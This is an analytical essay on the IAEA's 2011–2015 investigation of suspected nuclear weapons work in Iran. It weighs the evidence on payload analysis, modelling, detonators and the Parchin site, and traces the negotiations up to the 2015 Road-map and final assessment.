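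In 2015 Iran denied that the AMAD Plan, the Orchid Office or any coordinated weapons programme had existed, but it confirmed a "significant proportion" of the IAEA's information about the organisations involved. The IAEA concluded that before the end of 2003 Iran had a structure "suitable for the coordination" of weapons-relevant work, a finding that on its own shows only that coordination was possible. In its overall assessment the IAEA went further, writing that the activities had taken place "as a coordinated effort".

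The Agency found some activities after 2003 but no coordinated effort. In the Belfer Center's *Reading the IAEA’s Report on Possible Military Dimensions in Iran’s Nuclear Program*, Heinonen described the work up to 2009 as "less coordinated and stepped down", which, unlike the Agency's wording, leaves room for some continuing direction. The difference matters because a few scattered projects might be what remains of a closed programme, while projects that still have a common leader could be a way of continuing it. The Agency also had less information on the later years, so its finding for that period is weaker than its finding for the years before.

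### The payload analysis

The Agency set out its reasoning about a weapon most explicitly in a chart in Attachment 2 of the 2011 report. It started from the Project 111 papers on the Shahab-3 missile. According to these, six engineering groups studied how to fit a new spherical payload into the missile's existing payload chamber. They modelled at least 14 successive versions on a computer to see whether the chamber and its contents would survive launch and flight. They also allegedly had prototype parts made in Iranian workshops and considered physical stress tests.

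The Agency wrote that the studies might be relevant to a non-nuclear payload, although it called them "highly relevant" to a nuclear weapon programme. Because the evidence did not establish what the payload was, the Agency worked by elimination, with help from experts from member states other than those that had supplied the information.

The chart has a column for each of six possible payloads: biological, chemical, conventional high explosive, electromagnetic pulse (a burst of energy that disables electronics), satellite and nuclear. Six rows list design features and a seventh covers the whole package. The analysts graded each combination as likely, possible, unlikely or impossible.

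The features were the payload's mass and size, a high-voltage generator, an explosion in the air, multiple detonators, the lack of both antennas and any means of releasing the contents, and a deep shaft shown in a sketch of a test.

These features would rule out the alternatives. Chemical and biological weapons have to spread their contents, and a satellite has to leave the missile and send signals, so none of them could work sealed inside a chamber with no release mechanism or antenna. Conventional explosive could remain sealed, but exploding it high in the air would waste much of its force, and testing it does not require a deep shaft. An explosion in the air and an underground test both make sense for a nuclear device.

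The Washington Times (2011) reported that the chart rated all the characteristics as "likely" for a nuclear device and the payload as unlikely to be chemical, biological, conventional or a satellite. In the text of the Annex, the Agency made the narrower claim that it had ruled out every option except a nuclear one among payloads that could be expected to explode in the air. That conclusion therefore depends on both the missile drawings in area 11 and the firing system in area 12. Iran dismissed the information on the firing system as "an animation game".

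The Secretariat presented the chart to member states in February 2008, and in Tehran that May the Agency asked Iran for its view of the analysis. Iran agreed that the underlying information, if true, would constitute a programme to develop a nuclear weapon. According to a leaked US diplomatic cable reproduced in Scoop's *IAEA/Iran* (2008), Herman Nackaerts, then an Agency director, told member states that November that Iran had reached the same conclusion from the technical data alone. Iran had not accepted that the material was authentic or admitted to any such work. Nackaerts added that the Agency had not given an opinion on authenticity either, although it considered the information as a whole credible.

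### What elimination can prove about disputed papers

The payload analysis indicates what the papers describe if they are genuine, not whether they are genuine. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that they are genuine and, before seeing the chart, a 60 per cent chance that a genuine set would describe a nuclear payload. The chance that the papers came from a real warhead project is then 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent. If the chart raises the second figure to 95 per cent, the result rises to about 67 per cent. Even if the chart ruled out every non-nuclear payload, the result would be only 70 per cent. For an analyst who starts with a 30 per cent chance that the papers are genuine, the limit is 30 per cent. These numbers are also only illustrative.

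Eliminating the alternatives does little to show whether the papers are genuine. A real warhead team would produce drawings that fit only a warhead, but so would a competent forger trying to incriminate Iran. If anything, a forger would have more reason to remove every innocent explanation, because real engineering records often contain unexplained details. The argument about authenticity therefore had to rest on the checks of the documents' origins rather than on the chart.

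Even so, the chart ruled out the possibility that the papers were genuine but described an ordinary missile project. Iran had admitted the detonator work but denied its alleged purpose. After May 2008 it could not easily do the same for the payload, and had to maintain that the papers were false.

Ruling out alternatives also works only if the list of alternatives is complete and the features belong to the same object. The Agency considered five alternatives to a nuclear payload, and Iran does not appear to have proposed another. The second condition is more doubtful, since the shaft appears in a sketch of a test while the size and mass relate to the missile. If the test and the missile were unrelated, the shaft would not be evidence about the payload. The other features would still count against a chemical weapon or a satellite, but the case against a conventional warhead would be somewhat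 weaker.

In 2015 the Agency verified that two workshops named in the papers existed, with features and capabilities consistent with the descriptions. This makes it less likely that someone invented the papers from scratch, though an intelligence service could have learned about real workshops from an informant and included them in a forgery. The visits did not establish that the workshops had made warhead parts.

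### Modelling: from a report to an assessment

The Agency's position hardened most on computer modelling. In 2011 it relied on information from two member states about studies in 2008 and 2009 that allegedly simulated how a uranium core would behave under compression and how large the resulting explosion would be. The Agency had seen the models and the results, and it asked Iran for an explanation.

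It also described more ambiguous activity. Member states reported that Iranians had sought training abroad in relevant calculations in 1997, that arrangements for a calculation centre had followed in 2005, and that a senior defence official had asked a Tehran university for help with calculations about a compressed uranium sphere. The Agency itself found Iranian scientific papers on how neutrons move through materials, which is also relevant to reactor design.

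Iran answered questions about these papers in October 2014. It said they came from the past and current work of a named researcher who had completed a doctorate, and in April 2015 it showed the Agency his thesis. It denied that anyone in Iran had ever modelled a nuclear explosive device.

The Agency then compared the published papers with the studies the member states had described. It found some matching text and similarities in dimensions and other parameters. In December 2015 it assessed that Iran had modelled a nuclear device before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009.

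The matching text is the most interesting evidence here because Iranian researchers published the papers that the studies match. It suggests that the studies came from the same researchers or from someone who had read their work. A forger could have copied phrases from a published paper to make a false study look Iranian, unless the study reached the Agency before the paper appeared, but the Agency did not give the dates.

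Kelley criticised the Agency for making a new allegation about work as late as 2009 without persuasive evidence or an identifiable source. Two states had already made the allegation in the 2011 Annex, but the Agency now vouched for it. His complaint about the evidence is fair, though, because outsiders still could not check the studies or the comparison.

The Agency qualified its finding by calling the calculations incomplete and fragmented, and it noted that some of the explosives modelling also applied to conventional weapons. Such calculations are more consistent with exploratory research than with completing a design, but they might also be part of a larger body of work that the Agency had not seen.

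### The neutron initiator: a weaker indicator

In 2011 the Agency based its concern about the initiator on reports from unnamed states. One state said that Iran had worked on small capsules suitable for holding the initiator's nuclear material, and another said that Iran might have tested such components. A member state also reported a four-year programme, starting around 2006, to validate the design. Iran replied in 2015 that it had done no practical or theoretical work on initiators of this kind.

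The Agency then reported that, even before the Road-map, it had come to regard one of the indicators that Iran had manufactured such initiators as "weaker than previously considered". It did not identify the indicator or explain why its view had changed. The final assessment's overall conclusions do not mention the initiator, so it is unclear how much of the 2011 concern remained.

If the indicator weakened because the Agency had found a fault in the state that supplied it as a source, the Agency would have had reason to re-examine any other areas on which that state had supplied information. If the evidence was only technically ambiguous, for example because a component had a second use, the other areas would be unaffected. Outsiders could not tell which was the case.

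Kelley also objected to the Agency discussing a university's neutron equipment under the same heading, because this could suggest that Iran was still doing weapons work. The equipment appears to be unrelated to a weapon's initiator. But Iran had supplied information on neutron research in response to the Agency's questions, so the Agency had a reason to record what its staff saw. The visit neither supported nor weakened the original allegation.

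The Agency judged the indicator weaker but did not withdraw it. Ten years later, according to The Jerusalem Post, the Agency assessed that Iran had tested initiators produced at Lavisan-Shian.

### The uranium metal document: possession without traceable use

Nobody disputed that Iran had the uranium metal document. In 2011 the Agency wrote that the document belonged to a larger package that included elements of a nuclear explosive design and was known to have been available to the clandestine supply network. The network had given Libya a similar package. After interviewing a member of the network in 2007, the Agency was concerned that Iran might have received more advanced design information than Libya did.

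At the briefing in November 2008, France said its experts believed the document's only use would be in developing nuclear weapons. Iran's ambassador replied that most of it was textbook material, and that Iran could have copied it before the Agency put it under seal if it had wanted to.

In 2015 the Agency found no indications that Iran had carried out activities which could be "directly traced" to the document or to design information from the network. Such a link is hard to establish, because engineers can learn from a document without leaving anything that connects their work to it. Iran told the Agency in September 2015 that it had done no metalworking specifically designed for nuclear devices. It also limited the search by refusing to discuss similar work for other purposes, where an inspector would have looked for a connection.

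The finding is a little surprising, because in 2011 the Agency had reported possible links to the network in other areas. It had said that the capsules for the neutron initiator were consistent with the design information the network allegedly gave Iran, and had described Iran's detonators as safer alternatives to the type in the network's weapon design. The Agency did not say in 2015 whether it had rejected these links or considered them too indirect. Both were similarities between designs, which might arise because Iran used the network's information or because engineers working on the same problem tend to reach similar answers.

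## Questioning Iran, 2012 to 2015

The Iranian officials and engineers who had taken part in the suspected work were best placed to explain it, but Iran had not engaged with the subject since August 2008. Ten days after the Agency issued the 2011 Annex, the Board called for more intense dialogue. The Agency did not manage to put questions to Iran on all twelve areas until September 2015.

### Ten rounds of talks about a plan

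Between January 2012 and May 2013, Agency and Iranian officials negotiated over the "structured approach", a plan for resolving the outstanding issues. According to the Director General's report that the UN Security Council circulated in May 2013, they held six rounds between January and early September 2012, three more between mid-December and mid-February, and a tenth in Vienna on 15 May. They never agreed on the plan, and the Agency could not begin substantive work on the issues.

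One dispute was over whether satisfactory answers from Iran would close an issue for good. The question came up repeatedly in an unfinished negotiating draft that Common Dreams described in 2012. Iran's ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, told IPS, a news agency, that the February 2012 talks had come close to a final agreement. On his account, they stalled mainly because the Agency insisted on being able to reopen issues that Iran had already answered to the Agency's satisfaction. Both positions were reasonable. Member states could send new information at any time, and the Agency would have had to ignore it if it had promised never to reopen an issue. But without closure, Iran could expect each answer to lead to more questions.

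Iran and the Agency also disagreed about when inspectors would visit Parchin, the military site with the suspected explosives chamber. Soltanieh said that the Agency demanded a visit during the February trip, although both sides had agreed that it would come later. In September 2012 the Board sided with the Agency and called for access to the sites "as a first step". *Moscow talks leave both parties frustrated*, by the British think tank BASIC, suggests that Iran did not want to give up leverage before it had a broader agreement with the six powers.

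The events of mid-2012 fit that explanation. Amano (2012) told the Board on 4 June that Iran and the Agency had "decided to agree" on the document during his visit to Tehran in May. Four days later Agency officials presented a revised draft that they said addressed Iran's earlier concerns, but the IAEA (2012) reported no progress. If the wording had been the only obstacle, the new draft should have helped, though only the Agency's account supports the claim that it addressed those concerns. After the tenth round of talks, Nackaerts (2013) acknowledged that a year and a half of negotiation had not produced a final text. In October 2013 the two sides concluded that they were deadlocked and dropped the document.

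### The Framework for Cooperation

On 11 November 2013, Amano and Ali Akbar Salehi, by then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, signed a Framework for Cooperation. The Agency and Iran would agree on small batches of "practical measures" for Iran to carry out, instead of planning the whole inquiry in advance. In the joint statement (IAEA, 2013), the Agency promised to take Iran's security concerns into account, partly through managed access, in which the host limits what inspectors can see. Later that month Iran reached an interim nuclear deal with the six powers.

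Iran and the IAEA started with the easier subjects. They agreed on eighteen measures in three stages, all listed in the Director General's report that the UN Security Council circulated in November 2014. The first six, from November 2013, covered matters such as access to a uranium mine and a heavy water plant, and none concerned weapons work. In February 2014 the two sides added seven more, including one on detonators. Iran was to carry out all seven by 15 May, according to the IAEA's *Practical Measures in relation to the Framework for Cooperation* (2014). The last five, agreed in May 2014, included two on weapons work, one about experiments with high explosives and the other about calculations of how neutrons move through materials.

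Iran carried out all fifteen measures on its declared programme before the end of 2014. By July 2015 it had carried out only one of the three measures on weapons work, the one on detonators.

Iran had until 25 August to implement the five measures from May 2014. In September the IAEA reported that Iran had implemented one on time and two late, and had begun discussions on the last two, which concerned explosives and neutron calculations. Those discussions began only on 31 August, according to *Iran Fails to Address Nuclear Bomb Concerns* (Dahl, 2014). At a meeting in October the Agency described its concerns in detail, and in November Iran offered some explanation of its published scientific papers, but the Agency still could not clarify either issue.

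The Agency had also invited Iran to propose the next batch of measures, but after the October meeting the IAEA (2014) reported that Iran had proposed none. A weakness of working step by step was that Iran could stop the process by not agreeing to another step.

### The detonator case

The Agency had information that Iran had developed fast-acting detonators in 2002 and 2003, along with equipment to fire several of them almost simultaneously. Under the detonator measure, the Agency asked Iran for information to assess the country's "stated need or application" for them.

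Iran said that in December 2000 its Ministry of Defence had decided to develop better detonators to make certain operations with conventional explosives safer. According to Iran, an industrial group connected to the ministry did preliminary work, and further work from 2002 succeeded. Iran also showed the Agency a video of experiments that it linked to its aerospace industry.

On 20 May 2014, Iran gave the Agency a list of five explosive accidents to support its claim that it had developed the detonators for safety reasons. The Agency found that the information did not fit the timeframe of the detonator programme and was unrelated to it. The list therefore did not support Iran's explanation, but the finding did not disprove it, since a ministry can want safer detonators without having had those accidents.

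At the same meeting, Iran said that around 2007 its oil and gas industry had identified a need for such detonators in devices that cut through equipment in deep boreholes. It presented results from a limited number of tests. Iran said it had suspended this requirement in 2008 because of the Agency's interest in the detonators, and work on single detonators for the industry began in 2013.

Amano discussed both explanations when he visited Tehran on 17 August 2014. In comments published by the IAEA (2014), he described the oil and gas work as "not inconsistent with specialized industry practices". He meant that the industry uses such detonators in this way, not that Iran had developed them for this reason.

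In *Communication Dated 19 September 2014 Received from the Permanent Mission* (2014), Iran's Permanent Mission claimed to have proved that Iran developed the detonators for the oil and gas industry, and declared the issue "closed now". Iran's own dates contradict this claim. A need that the industry identified around 2007 cannot explain why Iran developed the detonators in 2002 and 2003, though it might explain why Iran kept working on them.

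The critics also overstated their case. *Iran Refuses to Allay Suspicion of Nuclear Weapon Work*, from Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, described the detonator work, the explosives research and the neutron modelling as "uniquely useful for nuclear weapons", although the Agency had accepted that such detonators had a normal industrial use.

Iran returned to the safety explanation on 15 October 2015, the last day for activities under the Road-map, with a table of six more accidents. Iran dated all of them to the relevant period, which corrected the main fault of its earlier list, but at least one did not appear to involve a detonator. Iran may have searched its records more carefully, or it may have known by then which dates would fit.

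In the final assessment, the IAEA noted that Iran had not explained the activities that, according to the Agency's information, it had carried out between 2000 and 2003. The Agency concluded that the detonators were relevant to a nuclear device and had growing other uses. It did not rule on Iran's stated reason for developing them, although that was the subject of the measure.

### Whether to close issues one at a time

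Iran had expected the Agency to close the detonator issue once Iran had answered its questions. Amano replied that the Agency would need to assess all the outstanding issues "as a whole". Common Dreams (2014) contrasted this with the 2007 work plan, under which the Agency had closed six issues separately. Iran argued that assessing the issues together was inconsistent with the step-by-step approach it had signed, and that unauthenticated allegations did not form a system that anyone could assess.

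The Agency was right that it could not reach a final judgement on a dual-use activity like this one without considering the rest of the file. But its position also gave Iran less reason to keep answering questions. In its September 2014 communication, Iran named the Agency's late announcement on the detonators as one of the main reasons it had not finished the other two measures. That may have been an excuse, but Iran had raised the same concern about closure in 2012.

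### The Road-map and its questions

On 2 July 2015 Amano met Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, and the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, according to the IAEA's *August 2015 Board Report* (2015). On 14 July he and Salehi signed the Road-map, which set a date for almost every step. The JCPOA, which offered Iran relief from sanctions, was agreed the same day.

| Step | Deadline in 2015 | Completed |
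|---|---|---|
| Iran gives written explanations and documents | 15 August | 15 August |
| The Agency sends questions about ambiguities | 15 September | 8 September |
| Experts meet and the Agency visits locations in Iran | 15 October | 15 October |
| The two sides hold a wrap-up meeting | Before the final assessment | 24 November |
| The Director General issues the final assessment | 15 December | 2 December |

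In the Road-map, Iran and the IAEA left the Parchin site to a separate arrangement. Iran also said it would give the Agency a written assessment of the final report. According to the IAEA's *Communication dated 7 January 2016 received from the Permanent Mission* (2016), Iran sent a summary of its assessment that day, after the Board had closed the matter.

The Agency grouped its questions under the twelve headings of the 2011 Annex. For each heading, it first listed the indicators from the Annex that it wanted Iran to clarify. It then reviewed what it had learned since November 2011 from its own work, from Iran and from other member states, explained any implications for those indicators, and finally asked its questions.

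Judging by the Agency's description of its method, it would have started its inquiry into the detonators with their suspected development in 2002 and 2003. It would then have reviewed Iran's safety explanation, the five accidents and the oil and gas work, and asked about whatever these left unexplained.

This format made it hard for Iran to claim that it did not know what the Agency suspected, and it required the Agency to reconsider its 2011 indicators against newer evidence, including evidence in Iran's favour. Because the Agency showed Iran the evidence first, it could no longer test whether Iran would give matching details unprompted. But the Agency had already lost much of that advantage, since Iran had been able to read the indicators since 2011.

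Agency and Iranian experts met on seven days between 15 September and 14 October, and Agency staff worked at particular locations on five days. This was little time to cover twelve areas of work, some of it more than a decade old.

### Confirmation, denial and refusal

Iran confirmed many facts while denying that they had anything to do with weapons. It confirmed much of the information about organisations. It also confirmed that the foreign explosives expert had been in Iran from 1996 to 2001, but said he had worked on producing nanodiamonds. It acknowledged enquiring about a particular high-speed camera, but said the purpose was conventional and that it had never bought one.

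The Agency asked to visit the workshops that the alleged studies documentation linked to the missile work. On 30 September Iran showed short videos of three workshops and said it had filmed the third from outside because the business had closed. On 15 October it let Agency staff visit the two that were still operating. The suspected work dated from about twelve years earlier, so the visits could reveal little about what the workshops had made.

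Iran traced its military need for multipoint initiation technology to the mid-1990s and said that it had begun putting the project into operation in 2007. This left a gap between the two dates, and the experiment that most concerned the Agency had allegedly taken place within it, in 2003. Iran showed examples of a device for conventional munitions, but said that it had never specified how the device should perform and had taken only limited measurements. If so, the Agency had little test data to check Iran's account against.

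On other points Iran simply denied the allegations, which gave inspectors nothing new to examine. It denied those about the AMAD Plan and the neutron initiator, and it denied that a named company had tried to buy high-speed switches.

Iran also refused to discuss its computer modelling of high explosives, because of that work's "strong conventional military dimensions", or to discuss metalworking that was similar to weapons work but had another purpose. It would not specify the military purpose of its cylindrical work on multipoint initiation, and it gave no clarification when the Agency asked about its capabilities for scientifically monitored explosives research.

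Iran could have had legitimate reasons for these refusals, because any state would want to keep details of its munitions secret from an organisation with so many member states. But a conventional military purpose is the innocent explanation for a dual-use activity, so by refusing to discuss it, Iran withheld the evidence that might have cleared it. The Security Council had required Iran to give the Agency access to all the persons and documents it requested, but in the Road-map the Agency again agreed to take Iran's security concerns into account. The Road-map did not specify what would happen if Iran refused to answer.

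### People and documents

In November 2014 the Agency was still asking for timely access to all relevant information, documents, sites, material and personnel. In 2015 Iran answered mainly through written submissions and expert meetings that it arranged. In the final assessment the Agency named Mohsen Fakhrizadeh as the head of the suspected work but did not report interviewing him or seeing any of the records that, according to member states, staff had compiled when the AMAD Plan stopped.

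Iran also influenced who could question it. By October 2014 it had failed four times to issue a visa to one Agency staff member for technical meetings in Tehran. The Agency objected that it needed every expert it chose. Iran answered that issuing visas was its sovereign right, that three other new members of the team had received theirs on time, and that the staff member had a "certain nationality". Whatever Iran's reason, excluding a specialist could make weak technical answers harder to challenge.

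### Did the deadline work?

The argument for the fixed deadline is that Iran did much more in 2015 than before. Sixteen months of talks had produced no plan, and in twenty months under the Framework, Iran had implemented only one of the three measures on weapons work. Within two months of 15 August 2015, Iran had submitted written explanations, answered questions in the expert meetings and given the Agency access to the Parchin building, which the Agency had first asked to visit in February 2012. The Agency credited the Road-map with "a more substantive engagement".

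The deadline was probably not enough on its own, since Iran had missed the one in August 2014. In 2015 Iran also had a nuclear deal to protect, and the Agency had committed to deliver a final assessment by 15 December, which gave Iran something close to the end point it had sought since 2012.

The argument against the Road-map is that it rewarded Iran for taking part rather than for explaining. It set a deadline for Iran's explanations but no standard for judging them. On 15 October, the day Iran presented the six new accidents and opened the workshops, the IAEA (2015) announced that Iran and the Agency had completed the Road-map activities. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said the same day that Iran had met its commitments and that the Agency could now close the dossier "once and for all", according to the Iranian news agency Tasnim's *IAEA Can Close ‘Past, Present Issues’ over Iran’s Nuclear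 Case Forever* (2015).

When Amano presented his report, the IAEA described the Road-map as a process that would enable it to make an assessment. On that view, even a poor answer was useful, because the Agency could record that it was poor. It did so for Iran's account of the Parchin building, which it could check against satellite images and samples. Where it had less evidence of its own, as with the reason for the detonators, the only consequence for Iran of an incomplete answer was a sentence in the report.

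The deadline therefore did more to get Iran to answer than to help the Agency test the answers. A second round of written questions after 15 October would have let the Agency follow up on the late answers. The two sides met again on 24 November, but the Agency reported no new explanations from that meeting.

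## Physical checks: the Parchin building and the uranium balance

In two cases the Agency could take physical measurements as well as compare accounts. Inspectors could test samples from a building at Parchin, the military complex near Tehran, and weigh the uranium at a Tehran laboratory to check the result against Iran's records.

### The building that inspectors missed

In the early 2000s a member state told the Agency that Iran was testing high explosives at Parchin, possibly with nuclear material. In the Institute for Science and International Security's *In Response to Gareth Porter's Ridiculous Attack*, Albright says ABC News asked him to review a claim that Iran was about to conduct a weapons-related test there. He did not find the claim very credible, and the network did not broadcast it. But satellite images convinced him that Iran could test explosives for nuclear weapons at the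 site and that the Agency should take a look. He says Robert Kelley, then at the Agency, had independently reached the same conclusion. Kelley later became the most persistent critic of the Agency's case on Parchin.

Iran let inspectors into Parchin twice in 2005. They chose the areas from the satellite images available at the time, and none included the building later in question. They found nothing relevant. *Next Steps Forward for the IAEA and Iran* (Kelley, 2013) describes the building as one of hundreds at the site, so a clean result elsewhere in the complex was poor evidence about it.

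By 2011, member states had told the IAEA that Iran installed a large explosives chamber at Parchin in 2000 and constructed a building around it. The IAEA obtained commercial satellite images consistent with this. Iran later raised an earth bank between this building and a neighbouring one, which the IAEA took as a sign that Iran probably used explosives inside. According to the IAEA's information, the building was in use until late 2003, when the AMAD Plan reportedly stopped.

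The alleged chamber was a steel vessel strong enough to contain an explosion. The Agency believed that Iran had built it for hydrodynamic experiments with a substitute core. The Agency also noted that such a vessel could keep nuclear material from contaminating the site. If it did, samples from the site would contain little of that material, and the chamber itself would be the best evidence.

### The foreign expert

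Satellite images can show a large cylinder but not its purpose. The Agency's idea of that purpose came largely from the foreign explosives expert who had worked in Iran, whom news reports named as Vyacheslav Danilenko. According to Al Arabiya's *Soviet scientist denies helping Iran to develop atomic bomb*, he had spent decades at Chelyabinsk-70, a secret Soviet nuclear weapons centre. The Agency met him and read his publications, and reported that one of them helped to confirm the cylinder's construction date, some of its design features, and its capacity to contain explosions large enough for the suspected experiments.

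*Ex-Inspector Rejects IAEA Iran Bomb Test Chamber Claim* (Porter, 2011) reports that Danilenko denied any part in building such a chamber. He told RFE/RL that the Agency's description of him was "black PR". He did not deny that his Soviet work had been highly classified, or that he had lectured Iranian students on subjects related to detonation. His field was nanodiamonds, tiny diamonds that form in explosions and have uses from lubricants to medicine. Kelley reports that Danilenko said he had designed the chamber in his book to make them.

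Danilenko was a leading specialist in nanodiamonds, so this account is plausible. The Agency's account could also be true, because nanodiamond research and weapons research share much of their science. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Vyacheslav Danilenko Background Research and Proliferation Concerns* concludes that his nanodiamond experiments would have been directly important for understanding how explosives behave, so he could have taught Iranian engineers something useful for a weapon while doing the work he described.

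The match between the chamber and Danilenko's publications is harder to weigh. According to Kelley, it depended on six sentences in a book. Danilenko wrote there that he had been designing such a chamber in 1999 and 2000, but not that anyone had built it, and he did not connect it with Iran. Kelley suspects that the intelligence itself came from the book, which he thinks described a project planned in Russia. If he is right, the book does not independently confirm the intelligence. The Agency did not disclose when the member states had supplied their information, so outsiders cannot tell whether it predated the book. The satellite images did not depend on the book, but they could not confirm the chamber's purpose.

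Kelley also complains that the Agency left Danilenko's explanation of the chamber out of the final assessment. The Agency should have included it, since making nanodiamonds was the obvious innocent purpose for such a vessel. But Iran denied having any chamber at Parchin, and told the Agency that the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives.

### The request for access and the alterations

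The Agency asked to visit the building in February 2012. Nearly a year later Iran was still refusing, according to Kelley's *The IAEA and Parchin*. Meanwhile, commercial satellite images appeared to show workers shrouding the main building, removing or refurbishing parts of its outer walls and replacing part of the roof. Large amounts of liquid ran out of it. Workers also demolished five other buildings or structures and scraped and landscaped the ground over a wide area.

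US officials accused Iran of removing traces of what it had done at the site. Kelley (2012), in *Shooting at a Phantom*, thought that workers were probably laying the foundation for a new structure, and said this would become clear with time. The changes the IAEA listed in 2015 include demolition, refurbishment and landscaping, but no new building.

By then Kelley had another explanation. He argued in *The Missing Large Explosion Chamber at Parchin* (2015) that Iran most likely altered the site to find out how good the Agency's intelligence was. He added that he would expect someone removing traces of nuclear material to work on all sides of the building, and Iran had not. This is a fair point about the ground outside, though partial cleaning might still have removed the soil that mattered most. It does not explain the work on the building itself. An untouched building would also have been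 Iran's best evidence that nothing had happened there, so altering it was a damaging way to test the Agency.

The Agency judged only how the activities at Parchin affected its ability to verify, without needing to settle Iran's motive. Its judgement became firmer. The Wisconsin Project's *Parchin* quotes an earlier report in which the Agency wrote that the activities were "likely to have undermined" effective verification. In December 2015, after seeing the building, the Agency wrote that they had "seriously undermined" it.

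### Who took the samples

The Road-map's separate arrangement on Parchin was confidential, but on 19 August 2015 the Associated Press (AP) reported on a leaked draft. The Christian Science Monitor carried the story as *UN to let Iran inspect alleged nuke work site, news service reports*. According to the Lincoln Daily News, the AP's original story suggested that inspectors would be barred from the site and would have to rely on samples and information from Iranian technicians. The AP then published the draft's full text.

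In the Associated Press' *Text of draft agreement between IAEA, Iran* (2015), Iran was to supply photographs and videos of agreed locations, seven environmental samples from inside one building, and samples from two points outside the complex. Environmental sampling usually means wiping surfaces with cloth and examining the particles that stick to it. Iran would use its own equipment, once authenticated, and the Agency's containers and seals. The Agency would "ensure the technical authenticity" of the work. Afterwards the Director General would visit "as a courtesy by Iran". Two unnamed officials told the AP that the draft did not differ from the final agreement.

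Amano answered the next day that he was "disturbed" by statements that the Agency had given Iran responsibility for nuclear inspections. He called the arrangements technically sound and consistent with long-established practice, but said he was legally obliged not to publish them, so the public had only a leaked text and his assurance to go on.

Accounts of the September sampling do not fully agree. Western diplomats had told Reuters beforehand that Iranian technicians would take the samples while Agency experts at Parchin watched (*Samples taken at Iran's Parchin military site*). Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organisation, said afterwards that Iranian experts had taken them "in the absence of IAEA inspectors", as The Jordan Times reported. The Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site* likewise describes inspectors directing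 the work without being present.

Amano said in *IAEA Director General's Remarks to the Press on Visit to Iran* that the Iranian side "played a part in the sample-taking process by swiping samples" under the Agency's "responsibility and monitoring". He did not say where his inspectors were during the sampling. Erdbrink and Sanger (2015) reported in *Iran Submits Samples from Parchin to IAEA* that the Agency monitored the work with video, still cameras and GPS tracking. Most of the evidence therefore suggests that Iranians took the samples while inspectors supervised from a distance.

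Heinonen said he knew of no other case in which a country under investigation for possible weapons work had been allowed to collect the samples itself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UN agency* (2015). Amano replied that the Agency had, in certain circumstances, let states' representatives help with its verification work. The two statements can both be true, because Amano did not say that any of those states had been suspected of weapons work.

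Remote supervision prevents some kinds of cheating better than others. Cameras and location tracking make it difficult to swipe a different building, and the Agency's seals make it difficult to swap a sample later. Amano told the Associated Press that he was "very sure" the samples were authentic (*UN nuclear chief pushes back against critics of his agency's Iran probe*, 2015). But authentic samples can still be poor evidence if the technician wipes lightly, or if no inspector is in the room to notice a crack or a drain that deserves another swipe. The choice of points also mattered a great deal because only seven samples came from inside the building.

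Still, the results are evidence against crude tampering. If Iran had been free to doctor the samples, it could have added traces of the chemicals it claimed to have stored, but the Agency found none.

### What the visit and the samples showed

On 20 September 2015, Amano and his deputy for safeguards, Tero Varjoranta, became the first people from the Agency to enter the building. They saw no chamber or associated equipment, but they did see signs of recent refurbishment, an incomplete ventilation system and a floor with what the Agency called "an unusual cross-section", a phrase it did not explain.

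The empty building established very little about the past, because the alleged tests ended in 2003 and Iran had had twelve years to remove a chamber. The Agency therefore concluded only that the chamber was not there on 20 September 2015, the date of the visit. In 2011 it had written of a building that "houses" the chamber, so it apparently believed then that the chamber was still in place.

The Agency then tested Iran's explanation that the building had stored chemicals for explosives. Such storage should leave residues, but the samples contained no explosive compounds or precursors that would have indicated long-term storage. Their absence weakens Iran's account, but the refurbishment that could have removed traces of a weapons test could also have removed traces of stored chemicals.

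The satellite images challenged Iran's account more directly. At a meeting on 14 October, Iran disputed them by showing its own aerial photograph. The Agency then acquired new images from several sources, one of them commercial, and reported that they supported earlier indications of a large cylindrical object at the site in the summer of 2000. Because these images dated from 2000, the 2012 refurbishment of the building could not have affected them. From the samples and images together, the Agency concluded that its information did not support Iran's statements about the building, but it did not conclude that Iran had carried out the experiments.

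The samples also contained two particles of natural uranium that appeared to have been chemically processed. The Agency judged that two particles were too few to show a connection with the use of nuclear material. Kelley, who doubted that the tests had taken place, wrote in 2013 that they would probably have breached Iran's safeguards obligations if they had used even very small amounts of uranium.

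Kelley called the two particles meaningless without baseline samples showing how many such particles inspectors normally find in the area. He suggested that the samples from the 2005 visits might serve as a baseline, and recalled that the Agency had found no nuclear material in them. Two particles would look slightly more suspicious against a baseline of zero, but so few could have arrived on a visitor's boots.

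### What a negative result is worth after cleaning

A numerical example shows how the alterations reduced the value of the samples. The figures are illustrative, not estimates about Parchin.

Suppose an inspector starts at even odds on whether uranium tests took place in a building. If they did, sampling finds traces 80 per cent of the time when the building has not been cleaned, and 10 per cent when it has. If they did not, sampling gives a false alarm 1 per cent of the time.

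A sample taken before cleaning has a 20 per cent chance of being negative if there were tests and a 99 per cent chance if there were none. A negative result therefore lowers the probability of tests from 50 per cent to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.99), or about 17 per cent. After cleaning, the chance of a negative result if there were tests rises to 90 per cent. The inspector then learns almost nothing from a negative result, because the probability of tests falls only to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48 per cent.

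A positive result would still have been strong evidence against Iran. After cleaning, the chance of one was 10 per cent if there had been tests and 1 per cent if there had been none, so it would have raised the probability of tests to about 91 per cent. Sampling in 2015 was therefore worth attempting, although a negative result could no longer clear Iran. The 80 per cent figure is probably too high for Parchin, because a sealed chamber would have kept most of the traces inside, and whoever removed the chamber would have taken them away with it.

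The alterations are also evidence. If a state with something to hide is three times as likely as an innocent one to rebuild a site that inspectors have asked to visit, the work raises the probability that Iran was hiding something from 50 to 75 per cent. The negative samples then reduce it only to about 73 per cent. This result depends heavily on the assumed ratio of three, which Kelley would put close to one. The Agency did not publish a judgement of this kind.

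### Could the chamber have existed?

Kelley's most serious objections are about engineering. Danilenko described a very heavy steel vessel, partly encased in a large block of reinforced concrete. Kelley argues that Iran could not have made and installed it within months of its design. Intelligence reports named a factory in Arak as the manufacturer, but Kelley found nothing on its website to suggest it could do such work. A promotional website is weak evidence of what a factory could do fifteen years earlier, but the Agency did not report visiting the factory.

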